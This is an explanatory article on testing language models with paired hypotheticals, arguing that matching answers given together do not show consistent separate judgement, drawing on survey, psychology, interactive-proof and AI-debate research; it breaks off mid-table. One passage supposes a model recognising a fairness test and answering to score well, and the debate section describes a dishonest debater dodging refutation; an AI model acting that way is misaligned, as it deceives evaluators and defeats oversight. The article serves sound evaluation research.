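# Paired hypotheticals in language model evaluation: why answers given side by side do not show consistent judgement

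## What a paired test is meant to show

Paired hypotheticals are two invented scenarios that are alike except for one feature. Researchers give both to a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to find out whether that feature changes its answer. Most of these tests look for social bias, but researchers also use them to check whether a model applies a moral or legal standard evenly.

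In one example pair, a shop manager asks a model whether to dismiss an employee who took 50 dollars from the till. The employee is named Daniel in case A and Danielle in case B, and everything else is the same. The employee's gender, which the name conveys, is the critical feature, meaning the only one that differs between the two scenarios of a pair.

If the model advises the manager to dismiss Daniel, that answer alone reveals little about whether his gender affected it. The model would give the same advice if it treated any theft from an employer as grounds for dismissal, if it were harsher on men, or if it tended to go along with whatever a manager seemed to have in mind. Case B is an attempt to find out what the model would have answered had the employee been a woman and everything else the same. The fairness audit in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) follows this logic. It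 varied age, gender and nationality while keeping the task fixed, and so could trace differences in the replies to identity rather than to incidental wording.

AI companies run such tests on their own products. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested its own models and several competitors' models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair asked for help on one contested topic from two opposing political perspectives. Good essays for opposing sides cannot be identical, so Anthropic had a model grade whether both replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

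An inference from a pair of prompts is sound only if they differ in nothing but the detail being tested, which is harder to arrange than it looks. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check of 9,450 prompts in 1,890 groups. The prompts within each group should have differed only by race, but after the researchers removed the race term and corrected the articles around it, 1,729 groups (about 91%) still contained other differences. Even a clean swap changes words as well as meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. A harmless paraphrase of one sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, so the changes after the gender swap were not evidence that the model was especially sensitive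 to gender.

### How a language model answers

A language model takes in text and continues it. This text is called its context, and it includes earlier questions, the model's own earlier answers, and often developer instructions that the user never sees. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so an early token can settle much of what follows.

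Since chance enters at each step, the same prompt can produce different answers. A model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities of each possible answer to one prompt, and testers estimate it by asking many times. Suppose a model is asked about Daniel a hundred times and advises dismissal in 80 replies and a warning in 20. If its distribution for Danielle is the same, a tester who asks once about each will still get two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester can also miss a real change. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after an edit, so "yes" remains the likelier answer. A tester who asked once before the edit and once after it would get matching answers about 82% of the time.

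Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but this does not always remove it. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026), a study of legal deadlines, reports that models extracting dates from documents gave results that varied between runs at temperature zero.

Answering a question does not alter the model, and a fresh context contains nothing from the previous one. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because software resends the earlier turns with each new message. Some products also store conversations or carry notes from past chats into new ones. Unless such a feature is on, a model that answers about Danielle in a fresh context has no record of its answer about Daniel.

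In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers yes-or-no questions about it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot told to think of an object does not commit to one. It produces each reply to fit the conversation so far. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

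Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the observation into a proof. Suppose two secret words both fit the letters on display, and the next guess calls for a different reply depending on which word is the secret. A model that works from the visible conversation alone has the same distribution of replies in either case, so it cannot guarantee the right reply for both. Models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply do not escape this in a standard chat, which discards the reasoning between turns. (For some models OpenAI now lets developers carry that reasoning forward, so a tester has to check the settings.)

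Consistent answers, then, need not come from anything settled beforehand. The model may still have settled tendencies, since the same trained network processes Daniel's case and Danielle's, and training may well have left it inclined to treat small thefts as serious whoever commits them. A lasting disposition to judge a case in a certain way is called a latent assessment. Testers infer it from answers rather than observing it directly.

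### Cases together and cases apart

A tester can present the two cases jointly or separately. Joint presentation puts both cases in one context. It is simultaneous when the manager describes Daniel and Danielle in one message and asks about both. It is sequential when the manager asks about Daniel, receives an answer, and then asks about Danielle in the same conversation. Separate presentation puts each case in a fresh context that contains nothing about the other.

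The choice matters because the rest of the context can change an answer considerably. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared replies to the last message of a conversation with and without the earlier turns. Removing those turns materially changed the model's answer in a weighted 44.7% of cases, as judged by another model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that several models almost never gave way to a user's opinion in the same session as a questionnaire about themselves, but did so most of the time in separate sessions.

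In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate the tweets in 2,019 pairs on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first alone and then side by side. The tweets in each pair had the same intent, but one was in Standard American English and the other in African-American Vernacular English. The gap in ratings between the dialects was generally wider when the tweets were shown side by side, so showing two items together does not always make the answers more alike.

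A model often harmonises its answers to paired scenarios, meaning that it brings them into line because its context contains both scenarios or an earlier answer. If the model has just advised the manager to dismiss Daniel, that advice is in its context when it is asked about Danielle, and repeating it is an easy way to continue.

In a small test by Zhyrko and colleagues, which used linked questions about each legal case instead of paired scenarios, models stopped contradicting themselves when the questions were asked together, but their verdicts got no better. The six questions about each case included the filing deadline, the number of days by which the claim was late, and whether it was in time. When each question was sent in a separate request, GPT-5.4 contradicted itself on four of seven cases. When all six were sent together, it contradicted itself on none, but its correct verdicts fell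 from five to four. A smaller model, Gemma, went from contradictions in four of the five cases that the researchers could score to none in seven, while its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven. Seven cases are too few to establish that accuracy really fell. Some of the added consistency may also be legitimate, since a model that answers all the questions at once can work out the deadline once and reuse it.

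### Three meanings of "consistent"

When a tester shows the model both cases, reads "dismiss" twice and reports that the model is consistent, "consistent" could mean several things. The word is loosely defined even in the research literature. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines it broadly as using language similarly in similar settings, or avoiding contradictions.

A report that a model judges consistently may mean only that its answers match. Anyone can check this by reading the answers, and it is easy to quantify. One measure in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), the consistency rate, is the share of pairs that agree among a model's answers to the same input under different prompts or random seeds. A model that recommended dismissal for every employee in every story would score perfectly on a measure like that.

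It may also mean that the model can recognise that two cases are alike. Asked whether Daniel and Danielle deserve the same treatment for the same theft, a capable model will very likely answer yes. But a correct answer to this comparison does not show how the model handles either case alone. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, argue that a model able to state a moral principle may still violate it when the scenario is reframed. They posed variants of the same moral scenario within one school of ethics at a time, translated the replies into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. They tested small open models. The variants also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may reflect real differences between the questions.

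The most demanding claim is that the model judges each case by the same standard when it meets it alone. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give a definition that comes close to this. Call the prompt about Daniel x, the prompt about Danielle x′, and the model's reply Y. Let H(Y) stand for what matters in the reply: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The model meets their condition if, for every such behaviour h,

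p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

The replies may use different names and pronouns, but their advice and tone must not differ by more than chance explains. Each side of the formula depends on a single prompt that does not contain the other case. However, the formula compares behaviour, and a tester has to infer a standard from that behaviour.

Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Over a hundred fresh contexts for each case, a model might advise dismissing Daniel in 90 and Danielle in 60. Shown both cases at once, the same model might recommend dismissal for both and add that gender has no bearing on theft. Its answers would match and it would have recognised that the cases are alike, but it would still treat the two employees unequally when asked about each alone. Matching answers to a joint presentation therefore don't show that a model treats the cases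 equally when it sees them separately. The separate answers are the ones that matter to a manager dealing with a theft, who normally has only one employee to ask about.

### Whether the feature should matter

A tester who counts any difference between the answers as a fault has already judged that the critical feature is irrelevant. Few people would object to that judgement in the case of the theft from the till. But if both employees were called Daniel, and one had twenty years of blameless service and the other two weeks, some employers would treat them differently and defend doing so. Identical advice would then no longer be clearly right.

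Gender, race and religion can be relevant too. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, collected cases in which the law or an assessment of harm calls for treating groups differently. The US military draft applies only to men. A clothing shop that bans headwear for staff may apply the rule to an applicant's baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, which can cover a hijab. They also reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. One of these even required equal willingness to date people of any age or gender.

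A model can therefore give equal answers and be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that a model may use equal treatment as a shortcut when a question requires it both to spot a relevant group difference and to work out what follows from it. A procedure that separated the two steps improved results across ten models and four benchmarks. That fits the explanation, though splitting a hard question into parts might help for other reasons.

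Researchers handle the problem in different ways. Demir and colleagues labelled each of their roughly 2,500 pairs by whether the demographic detail affects what a correct response requires, using a policy they developed with domain experts. Yang and colleagues measure only whether a model is especially sensitive to a feature and leave open whether it should be. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. For Daniel and Danielle, a tester can at least write down the grounds for treating them alike before asking the model anything: the complaint concerns an act, both employees committed it, and nothing in the scenario connects the act to gender.

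## Why matching answers given together do not identify a stable judgement

Two models can give the same answers about Daniel and Danielle when asked about both together, even if only one of the models treats the two employees alike when asked about each separately. In an invented example, each model is first asked about one employee at a time, in a fresh context. Model S recommends dismissal with probability 0.6 for either employee, while model U recommends it with probability 0.9 for Daniel and 0.3 for Danielle. When the manager describes both cases in one message, each model gives both employees the same verdict, which is dismissal with probability 0.6 and a warning with probability 0.4.

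A tester who shows the pair to each model a thousand times will get about 600 replies from each that dismiss both employees and 400 that warn both. Neither model ever treats the two employees differently. A million more replies would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 dismissal rate but would not help the tester work out which model is S. Reading the explanations would not help either if both models write that gender has no bearing on theft.

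Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) gives the formal definition. Let θ stand for the quantities that nobody observes directly and γ(θ) for the distribution of data that they produce. The data identify θ if

γ(θ) = γ(θ̃) only when θ = θ̃,

so that no two different values of θ lead to the same data. In the example, θ is the pair of dismissal probabilities under separate presentation, with Daniel's given first, and γ(θ) is the distribution of verdicts when the model sees both cases at once. Since γ(0.6, 0.6) = γ(0.9, 0.3), the verdicts do not identify θ. A model with 0.3 for Daniel and 0.9 for Danielle could arrive at the same joint verdicts too, so the tester could not even tell which employee gets the harsher treatment.

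*Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026), which deals with a different measurement problem, groups together all the structures that would produce the same data. More sampling under the same protocol cannot separate them. The data identify a particular quantity if it has the same value in every structure in the group, a criterion the paper credits to Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950). Simultaneous presentation therefore identifies how often a model dismisses both employees when it sees both, but not the consistency gap, which is the difference between the answer distributions for the two scenarios under separate presentation. Measured by the probability of dismissal, that gap is 0 for S and 0.6 for U.

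A tester who infers a model's separate verdicts from its joint ones assumes that the model answers each case in a pair just as it would answer that case alone. This assumption is false for U and for any model that harmonises its answers, and the only way to check it is to collect separate answers as well.

A tester can quickly tell S and U apart by getting the answers separately. In twenty fresh contexts for each case, S would recommend dismissal about twelve times for Daniel and twelve for Danielle, while U would recommend it about eighteen times for Daniel and six for Danielle. The tester has to compare these rates rather than count matching pairs, since S's verdicts would differ in 48% of pairs by chance alone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives an unbiased estimator for the squared difference between two probabilities sampled in this way.

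### Asking about one employee and then the other

Asking about the employees one at a time can reveal more. Suppose the manager asks about Daniel first, and U always gives Danielle the same verdict. U now dismisses both employees in 90% of conversations and warns both in 10%. If the tester always starts with Daniel, U looks the same as a stable model that dismisses each employee with probability 0.9.

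U's decisions depend on which employee comes first. When the manager starts with Danielle, U dismisses both employees in only 30% of conversations. S dismisses both in 60% of conversations in either order.

| How the tester asks | Model S recommends dismissal | Model U recommends dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel alone | 60% | 90% |
| Danielle alone | 60% | 30% |
| Both in one message | 60%, same verdict for both | 60%, same verdict for both |
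| Daniel, then Danielle | 60%, same verdict for both | 90%, same verdict for both |
| Danielle, then Daniel | 60%, same verdict for both | 30%, same verdict for both |
| Both orders, results pooled | 60%, same verdict for both | 60%, same verdict for both |

The swap works because U gives its opening verdict before its context contains anything about the other employee. In the notation of *Beyond the Final Prompt*, f(P, u) is the answer to a full conversation and f(u) is the answer to its final message u alone, where P is everything before that message. At the start of a conversation P is empty, so the two are the same. U's opening verdicts, 0.9 for Daniel and 0.3 for Danielle, are therefore in effect answers to separate questions. When U reaches the other employee, P contains the first case and U's verdict on it, so the reply no longer shows what U would have recommended without them.

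A tester can easily lose this information by pooling results from both question orders. Experimenters often alternate the order of their questions so that order effects cancel out, which is called counterbalancing. If the tester runs equal numbers of conversations in each order and pools the results, U dismisses both employees in 60% of them (the average of 90% and 30%), as S does. To tell U and S apart, the tester has to keep the results for each order separate. The opening message also must not mention the other case, because a manager who begins "I have two employees to ask about, a man and a woman" has already put part of the comparison into the context.

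Swapping the order of two cases within a single message does not reveal U, because the model reads both before it replies. Danielle's case is already in its context even if it answers about Daniel first. If the answers change after the swap, that shows position matters, which it often does. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs shown together, and they picked the one listed first 63.5% of the time.

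A tester cannot identify a stable judgement from the agreement rate when the model answers both cases in one context, whether the cases are presented together or in sequence. Nor can the tester identify one from any other data collected only by presenting the cases together. If the cases are presented in sequence in a single order, the tester can identify the distribution of answers only for the first case. Using both orders and analysing them separately gives the distributions for both cases, but the tester could have obtained the same first answers from fresh contexts without asking the follow-up questions.

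### What joint answers can still reveal

S and U harmonise every time, but real models do not, and when harmonising is only partial, the agreement rate can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that U harmonises in 80% of its joint replies and S in 50%, and that in the rest each model judges both employees as if it had seen each case alone. U's verdicts will then agree about 87% of the time and S's 76%, so a tester who relied on agreement would prefer U.

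The mismatches are more informative if the tester records their direction. In a thousand joint replies, this version of U would dismiss Daniel and warn Danielle about 126 times, and do the reverse about 6 times. S would do each about 120 times. A lopsided split like U's is evidence that gender affects the model's verdicts even when both cases appear together and harmonising pushes the verdicts to match.

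A model that treats two cases unequally when it compares them may not do so when it assesses each alone, because the comparison may itself create the difference. Rozado gave each model pairs of CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. He then cleared the context and presented the same CVs with the names exchanged, so that any difference in their quality would cancel out. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in every model. But the models had to choose one candidate and could not give both the same verdict, so it is hard to tell from this result whether they would treat the candidates unequally when assessing each alone.

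When Rozado had the models rate each CV alone from 1 to 10, the preference almost vanished. Women's CVs scored higher on average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was not significant in any individual model. Rozado argues that a direct comparison is more likely to reveal biases that isolated ratings hide. That is plausible, because a ten-point scale is coarse and a model that rates both candidates 8 must still pick one when it compares them. But having to pick one may also give the names an influence that they do not have when each CV is rated alone. The results fit both explanations. The 56.9% figure is the relevant one for an employer who uses a model to choose between two finalists, while the ratings are more relevant for an employer who has it score applications one by one.

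Some inconsistencies persist in a shared context even without a forced choice. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for giving language models personality questionnaires with earlier exchanges kept in context, compared answers to 38 pairs of similar statements and 73 pairs of opposed ones. A consistent model should score "You take charge" and "You try to lead others" on the same side of the scale, and "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say" on opposite sides. The models were consistent on the similar statements but struggled with the opposed ones. A model that gave every statement the same high score would be consistent on every similar pair and inconsistent on every opposed pair, so good results on similar statements may reflect repetition.

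A tester can use the same device on paired hypotheticals by asking whether to dismiss Daniel and whether to keep Danielle. A model that merely repeats "yes" will then give opposite verdicts. The device would not detect U, which repeats its first verdict however the second question is worded.

Not every answer changes when the context does. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, most models showed strong stereotyping whether or not the researchers gave the questionnaire and the task in the same session. For behaviour like that, answers given together might be a fair guide to answers given separately, but a tester would have to run both to find out.

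Joint presentation is also the natural way to test whether a model can recognise that two cases are alike, because the model needs both cases to compare them. The test must include some pairs that differ in a way that matters. For example, if Daniel took 50 dollars and Danielle took 5,000, a model that answers "treat them the same" for every pair will get that pair wrong. U might pass the whole test. If so, when a manager catches two employees in the same week and asks about both at once, U would recommend equal treatment for them if their cases are alike.

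### Questioning provers in separate rooms

A closely related problem arises in the theory of interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true by answering its questions. The verifier has limited time, can choose its questions at random and has no reason to trust the prover. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, study the case of several provers who cannot communicate with one another. They illustrate it with two suspects in a bank robbery. Innocent suspects will convince the police more easily if they are questioned in separate rooms, because each can confirm the other's story without having heard it.

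The formal argument compares provers with an oracle, a table of answers to every possible question that is fixed before the questioning begins. Unlike an oracle, a single prover in one conversation can let its later answers depend on earlier ones. Fortnow and colleagues prove that a verifier with several separated provers can check exactly the same statements as a verifier with an oracle. Separating the provers therefore helps the verifier as much as fixing every answer in advance would.

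Half of their proof shows how a verifier can force provers to behave like a fixed table of answers. The verifier puts a large pool of provers in random order, asks each question of the next n, and rejects the statement if they disagree. It uses no prover twice, so none can adapt its answer to an earlier question. The pool's majority answers define a table, and by assumption any table has only a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Dishonest provers could do better only if all n provers answering a question differed from the majority. The pool is large enough that at most two thirds of the unused provers can differ from the majority on any question, so the chance that all n do is at most (2/3)ⁿ, which is less than 2% for n = 10.

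This makes the verifier much more powerful. With one prover, it can check any statement in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With two, it can check any statement in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the verifier to read. Most theorists believe NEXP is the larger class, though nobody has proved it.

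In a sequential test, U is like the single prover, since it can make its verdict on Danielle consistent with the one it gave on Daniel. When each case is presented in a fresh context, U is like the oracle, because its training and settings fix the answer distribution for every prompt before the tester asks anything.

Fortnow and colleagues also correct a mistake from an earlier version of their paper that matters for how testers batch questions. They had assumed that if the provers cannot communicate, several rounds of a protocol run at once will behave like independent rounds. They refute this with a small game. Each of two provers receives a random bit and may change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 to a 0. The provers win if they end up with different bits, and their best chance of doing so is 1/2. If two games played at once were independent, the best chance of winning both would be 1/4. But each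 prover can look at both of its bits and set them both to 1 unless both are 0. The provers then win both games whenever exactly one of them received two 0s, which happens with probability 3/8.

The provers gain this advantage without communicating, because each sees all of its own questions before answering any. Testers create a similar situation when they save time by putting Daniel's case in one request with nine unrelated cases and Danielle's in another with nine more. The two cases are still separate, but the model can adjust each answer in light of the others in the same request, so the ten answers in a request are not ten independent observations.

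### Cross-examination in debate

The same idea later appeared in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an idealised version with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

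When researchers at OpenAI tried out debates between people in 2019, they found that a dishonest debater could escape refutation by using a vague term and deciding later what it meant. Suppose a debater claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the lower range, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the upper one. Each list looks defensible on its own, and the judge may not notice that 5 appears in both.

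The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question copies of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copies cannot communicate and have no access to the later transcript. A copy asked whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 has no information about which half of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If the copies consistently answer no, the upper range contains only one prime and that half of the argument fails. If they consistently answer yes, the honest debater can attack the double counting. If they disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In the idealised version, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the same gain a verifier gets from a second prover.

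Cross-examining U would mean going back to before the manager mentioned Daniel and asking about Danielle instead. If that takes us back to the start of the conversation, this is the same as presenting the two cases separately.

One limit of the analogy is that the verifier in the proof rejects a statement as soon as two provers disagree, whereas copies of a language model can disagree by chance alone. Five copies of S asked about Daniel would all give the same answer less than 9% of the time, so a tester who applied the verifier's rule would usually reject S, even though its disposition is perfectly stable.

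A more important difference is that copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set by training), so they can agree without communicating, as suspects can if they rehearsed a story before their arrest. This makes their agreement less informative. People discussing cross-examination had the same worry. The researchers could not copy human debaters, so they suggested teams of two in which one member leaves the room and later answers the same question. One commenter objected that the absent member might succeed by predicting the partner's answer. Another pointed out that both members could always say "yes" to yes-or-no questions, and suggested randomly reversing the wording.

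In an interactive proof, agreement of this kind does no harm. Honest provers are supposed to answer from one shared table, and the verifier tests their answers against the mathematical statement, so provers who rehearse a false claim together still fail. A tester has nothing comparable to check a verdict on Daniel against. If ten copies all recommend dismissing him, that is good evidence of how the model is disposed to answer, but because the copies are the same model, their agreement adds little support to the view that he deserves it. Equal answer distributions for Daniel and Danielle in fresh contexts rule out harmonising, but the agreement could still come from something other than judgement. Both copies might be recalling the same familiar story about a theft from a till, or each might have recognised a fairness test and given the answer that scores well on such tests.

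## How seeing both cases changes the judgement of each

Model U harmonises by definition, but people and real language models also judge a case differently when they see another beside it. One reason is that comparison draws attention to differences. If a manager describes only Daniel's theft, the model has little reason to think about gender. When Danielle's identical theft appears next to it, gender stands out because only the names and pronouns differ. Seeing both cases also makes it easier to think of a rule that covers them, such as "the same theft gets the same penalty".

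### Judging options side by side or alone

Psychologists have studied this effect in people. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people valued the same options either together or one at a time. In one, students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 on average against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800 on average, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700.

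Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals with their evaluability hypothesis. Some attributes are easy to judge in isolation and others are hard. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but they had little idea whether 10 KY programs, or 70, was a lot. A student who saw one candidate could judge the grades but not the experience, so the salary depended largely on the grades. A student who saw both could tell that one candidate had written seven times as many programs as the other. Experience then counted for more, while the comparison helped less with grades, which were already easy to judge. The preference reverses if the attribute that gains weight matters enough or the options differ enough on it.

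How easy an attribute is to judge depends on what the judge knows about it. In another experiment, 294 students each rated an applicant called Jane, who had taken an unfamiliar entrance exam. Among students who knew nothing about the range of scores, the average rating out of 10 was 5.13 when Jane had scored 1,100 and 5.84 when she had scored 1,400. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

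If missing knowledge causes the reversal, supplying that knowledge should remove it. An experiment with two CD players tested this. One player held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students learned that less distortion meant better sound, and some also learned that distortion in most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. All the students then said how much they would pay.

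| What the students knew and saw | Player with clearer sound, 5 discs | Player with more distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range, one player | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range valued the clearer player more highly even when they could not compare it with the other, but students who did not know the range did so only when they could compare the two.

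In a paired hypothetical, the closest parallel is a critical feature that comes in degrees. Suppose one employee stole 50 dollars and another stole 200. Most people can judge theft on its own, but it is harder to say whether stealing 50 dollars is minor or serious without a comparison. The evaluability hypothesis therefore implies that the sum will affect verdicts more when both cases are shown together. A tester who sees different verdicts on the pair cannot assume that the model would be as sensitive to the sum when given only one case.

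Gender fits the hypothesis less well. Hsee and colleagues assume that people care about the attribute and know which values of it are better, and neither should be true of a thief's gender. Comparing the two cases still draws attention to gender, but how this affects the verdict depends on what the judge believes about treating men and women alike.

In one respect, models suit this kind of experiment better than people do. A person who judges two options at different times may remember the first while judging the second, so Hsee and colleagues count separate evaluation as pure only when different people judge each option. A model that judges each case in a fresh context has no memory of the other case. A tester can therefore get purely separate judgements of Daniel and Danielle from the same model, which is impossible with the same person.

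### Even-handedness in opinion polls

In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries and whether those countries should admit American reporters, and they varied the order of the two questions. Schuman and Presser later repeated the experiment in a national survey, with questions about Russian and American reporters. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) gives the results of the repeat.

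When the question about Russian reporters came first, 57% of respondents would admit them. When it came after the question about American reporters, 76% would. Support for American reporters went the other way, from 83% when that question came first to 66% when it came second. (These percentages come from the counts in Smith's table, read in line with his text, because the table's column headings contradict the text and look swapped.)

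The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Respondents who hear only the question about Russian reporters may think about communism or spying, but those who hear both questions can see that it would be unfair to shut Russians out while expecting Russia to let Americans in. Smith describes the result as a conscious attempt to make the answers fit a principle that connects the two questions. The first answer also matters, because it determines what an even-handed second answer would be.

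Matching answers are weak evidence of even-handedness here, as they were for model U. About 90% of respondents gave the same answer to both questions when the Russian one came first, and about 88% did when the American one came first. But the opening answers, given before people had heard the other question, differed by 25 percentage points. If everyone had answered both questions as they would have answered them first, at least a quarter would have treated the two groups of reporters differently, compared with the 10 to 12% who did so in the actual interviews. With roughly 170 people in each group, the 25-point difference could be off by about nine points either way, but even the low end of that range would imply more unequal treatment than the paired answers show.

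A 1982 question about compulsory national service gave a similar result for gender. Smith reports that 43.4% of respondents strongly favoured a year of service for young men when that question came first, compared with 33.1% when it followed a question about young women. The drop came mainly or entirely from people who opposed service for women, which we would expect if they were trying to treat men and women alike.

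Seeing two options together can make people care less about equality. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people took the role of a homeowner in a dispute with a neighbour and judged possible settlements. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When people saw the two settlements together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. An unequal split is easy to dislike on its own, but the extra $100 is obvious only next to the $500 payment.

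Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, note that many experiments found no effect of question order, even when the questions were closely related. They also report early evidence that one order effect, on questions about abortion, disappeared when unrelated questions came between the two. But Smith cites further experiments in which an earlier question still affected a later one despite the questions in between. A tester therefore can't rely on a few unrelated questions to stop Daniel's case from affecting the verdict on Danielle.

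### Language models rating sums of money

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that comparison can have a similar effect on models. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings are only self-reports, and Marks and Vollberg do not claim that the models feel anything. In one condition they gave each of the 40 outcomes its own prompt, and in another they put all 40 in a single prompt.

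They described the strength of each rating with a curve of the form

rating = β × x^ρ,

where x is the sum of money, β sets the overall scale and ρ determines how quickly the rating grows. If ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the sum hardly matters. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, completed the task both ways. Their values of ρ were roughly 0.16 to 0.20 when they rated each outcome alone and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all of them together. With ρ at 0.2, a win ten times as large gets a rating about 1.6 times as high. With ρ at 0.98, it gets one about 9.5 times as high.

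The joint prompt also asked for a numbered list of ratings, which might by itself lead a model to spread its answers across the scale. This is probably not the whole explanation, because ρ also rose, to between 0.34 and 0.56, in a third condition where the models rated one outcome at a time with their own earlier ratings in view and the format had not changed. Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern when they replaced the sums with rises and falls in a stock's price.

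The wins and losses also form pairs. A £5 win and a £5 loss differ only in direction, so a tester can check whether a model rates them equally strongly. GPT-5 nano rated wins more strongly than equal losses when it saw each alone, but its ratings did not differ significantly when it saw them together. Kimi K2.5 also rated wins more strongly when it saw each alone, but rated losses slightly more strongly when it saw them together. A tester who collected only joint ratings would have concluded that GPT-5 nano gives wins and losses equal weight, and would have been wrong about which of the two Kimi K2.5 weights more. These are only two models, but the result is close to the invented case of U, whose unequal treatment of the employees disappears when it sees both together.

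### Asking several questions about one text

A model's judgement of a single case can also change when it has to answer several questions at once. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (preliminary draft, January 2026), Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues tested four models that researchers might use to label texts. Each model scored one description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria. The researchers collected 30 sets of scores using a separate prompt for each criterion and 30 using one prompt that listed all ten.

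Of the 40 average scores (ten criteria for each of four models), 31 differed between the two methods at the 5% significance level, compared with about two expected by chance. In all four models, scores shifted for the team, the products and services, the innovation and value proposition, and the structure of the summary. The researchers measured each shift as the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one set into the other. Most shifts were small to moderate. The largest was about 15 points, in GPT-4o's scores for the structure of the summary.

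Reordering the criteria within the joint prompt also changed many of the scores. This suggests that a model does not treat a list of questions as separate tasks, even when they look independent. The study involved a single business, so it did not test how one case affects the judgement of another. It is more relevant to a tester who asks in one prompt whether Daniel should lose his job, how serious the theft was and whether he deserves a second chance. Those answers may differ from the ones the model would give if asked each question separately, even if the prompt never mentions Danielle.

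### Picking the better of two answers

None of these experiments shows whether joint answers are better, because there is no agreed correct salary for a KY programmer or correct feeling about winning £5. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which researchers can check the verdicts. They had models judge answers written by other models and compared the verdicts with human preferences. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it scores each answer without seeing the other, and the higher score wins.

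The study used 1,131 ordinary comparisons and 319 adversarial ones. In each adversarial pair, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not but looked more impressive. The figures below are the percentages of verdicts that agreed with the human judges.

| Judging model | Adversarial, apart | Adversarial, together | Ordinary, apart | Ordinary, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
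| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

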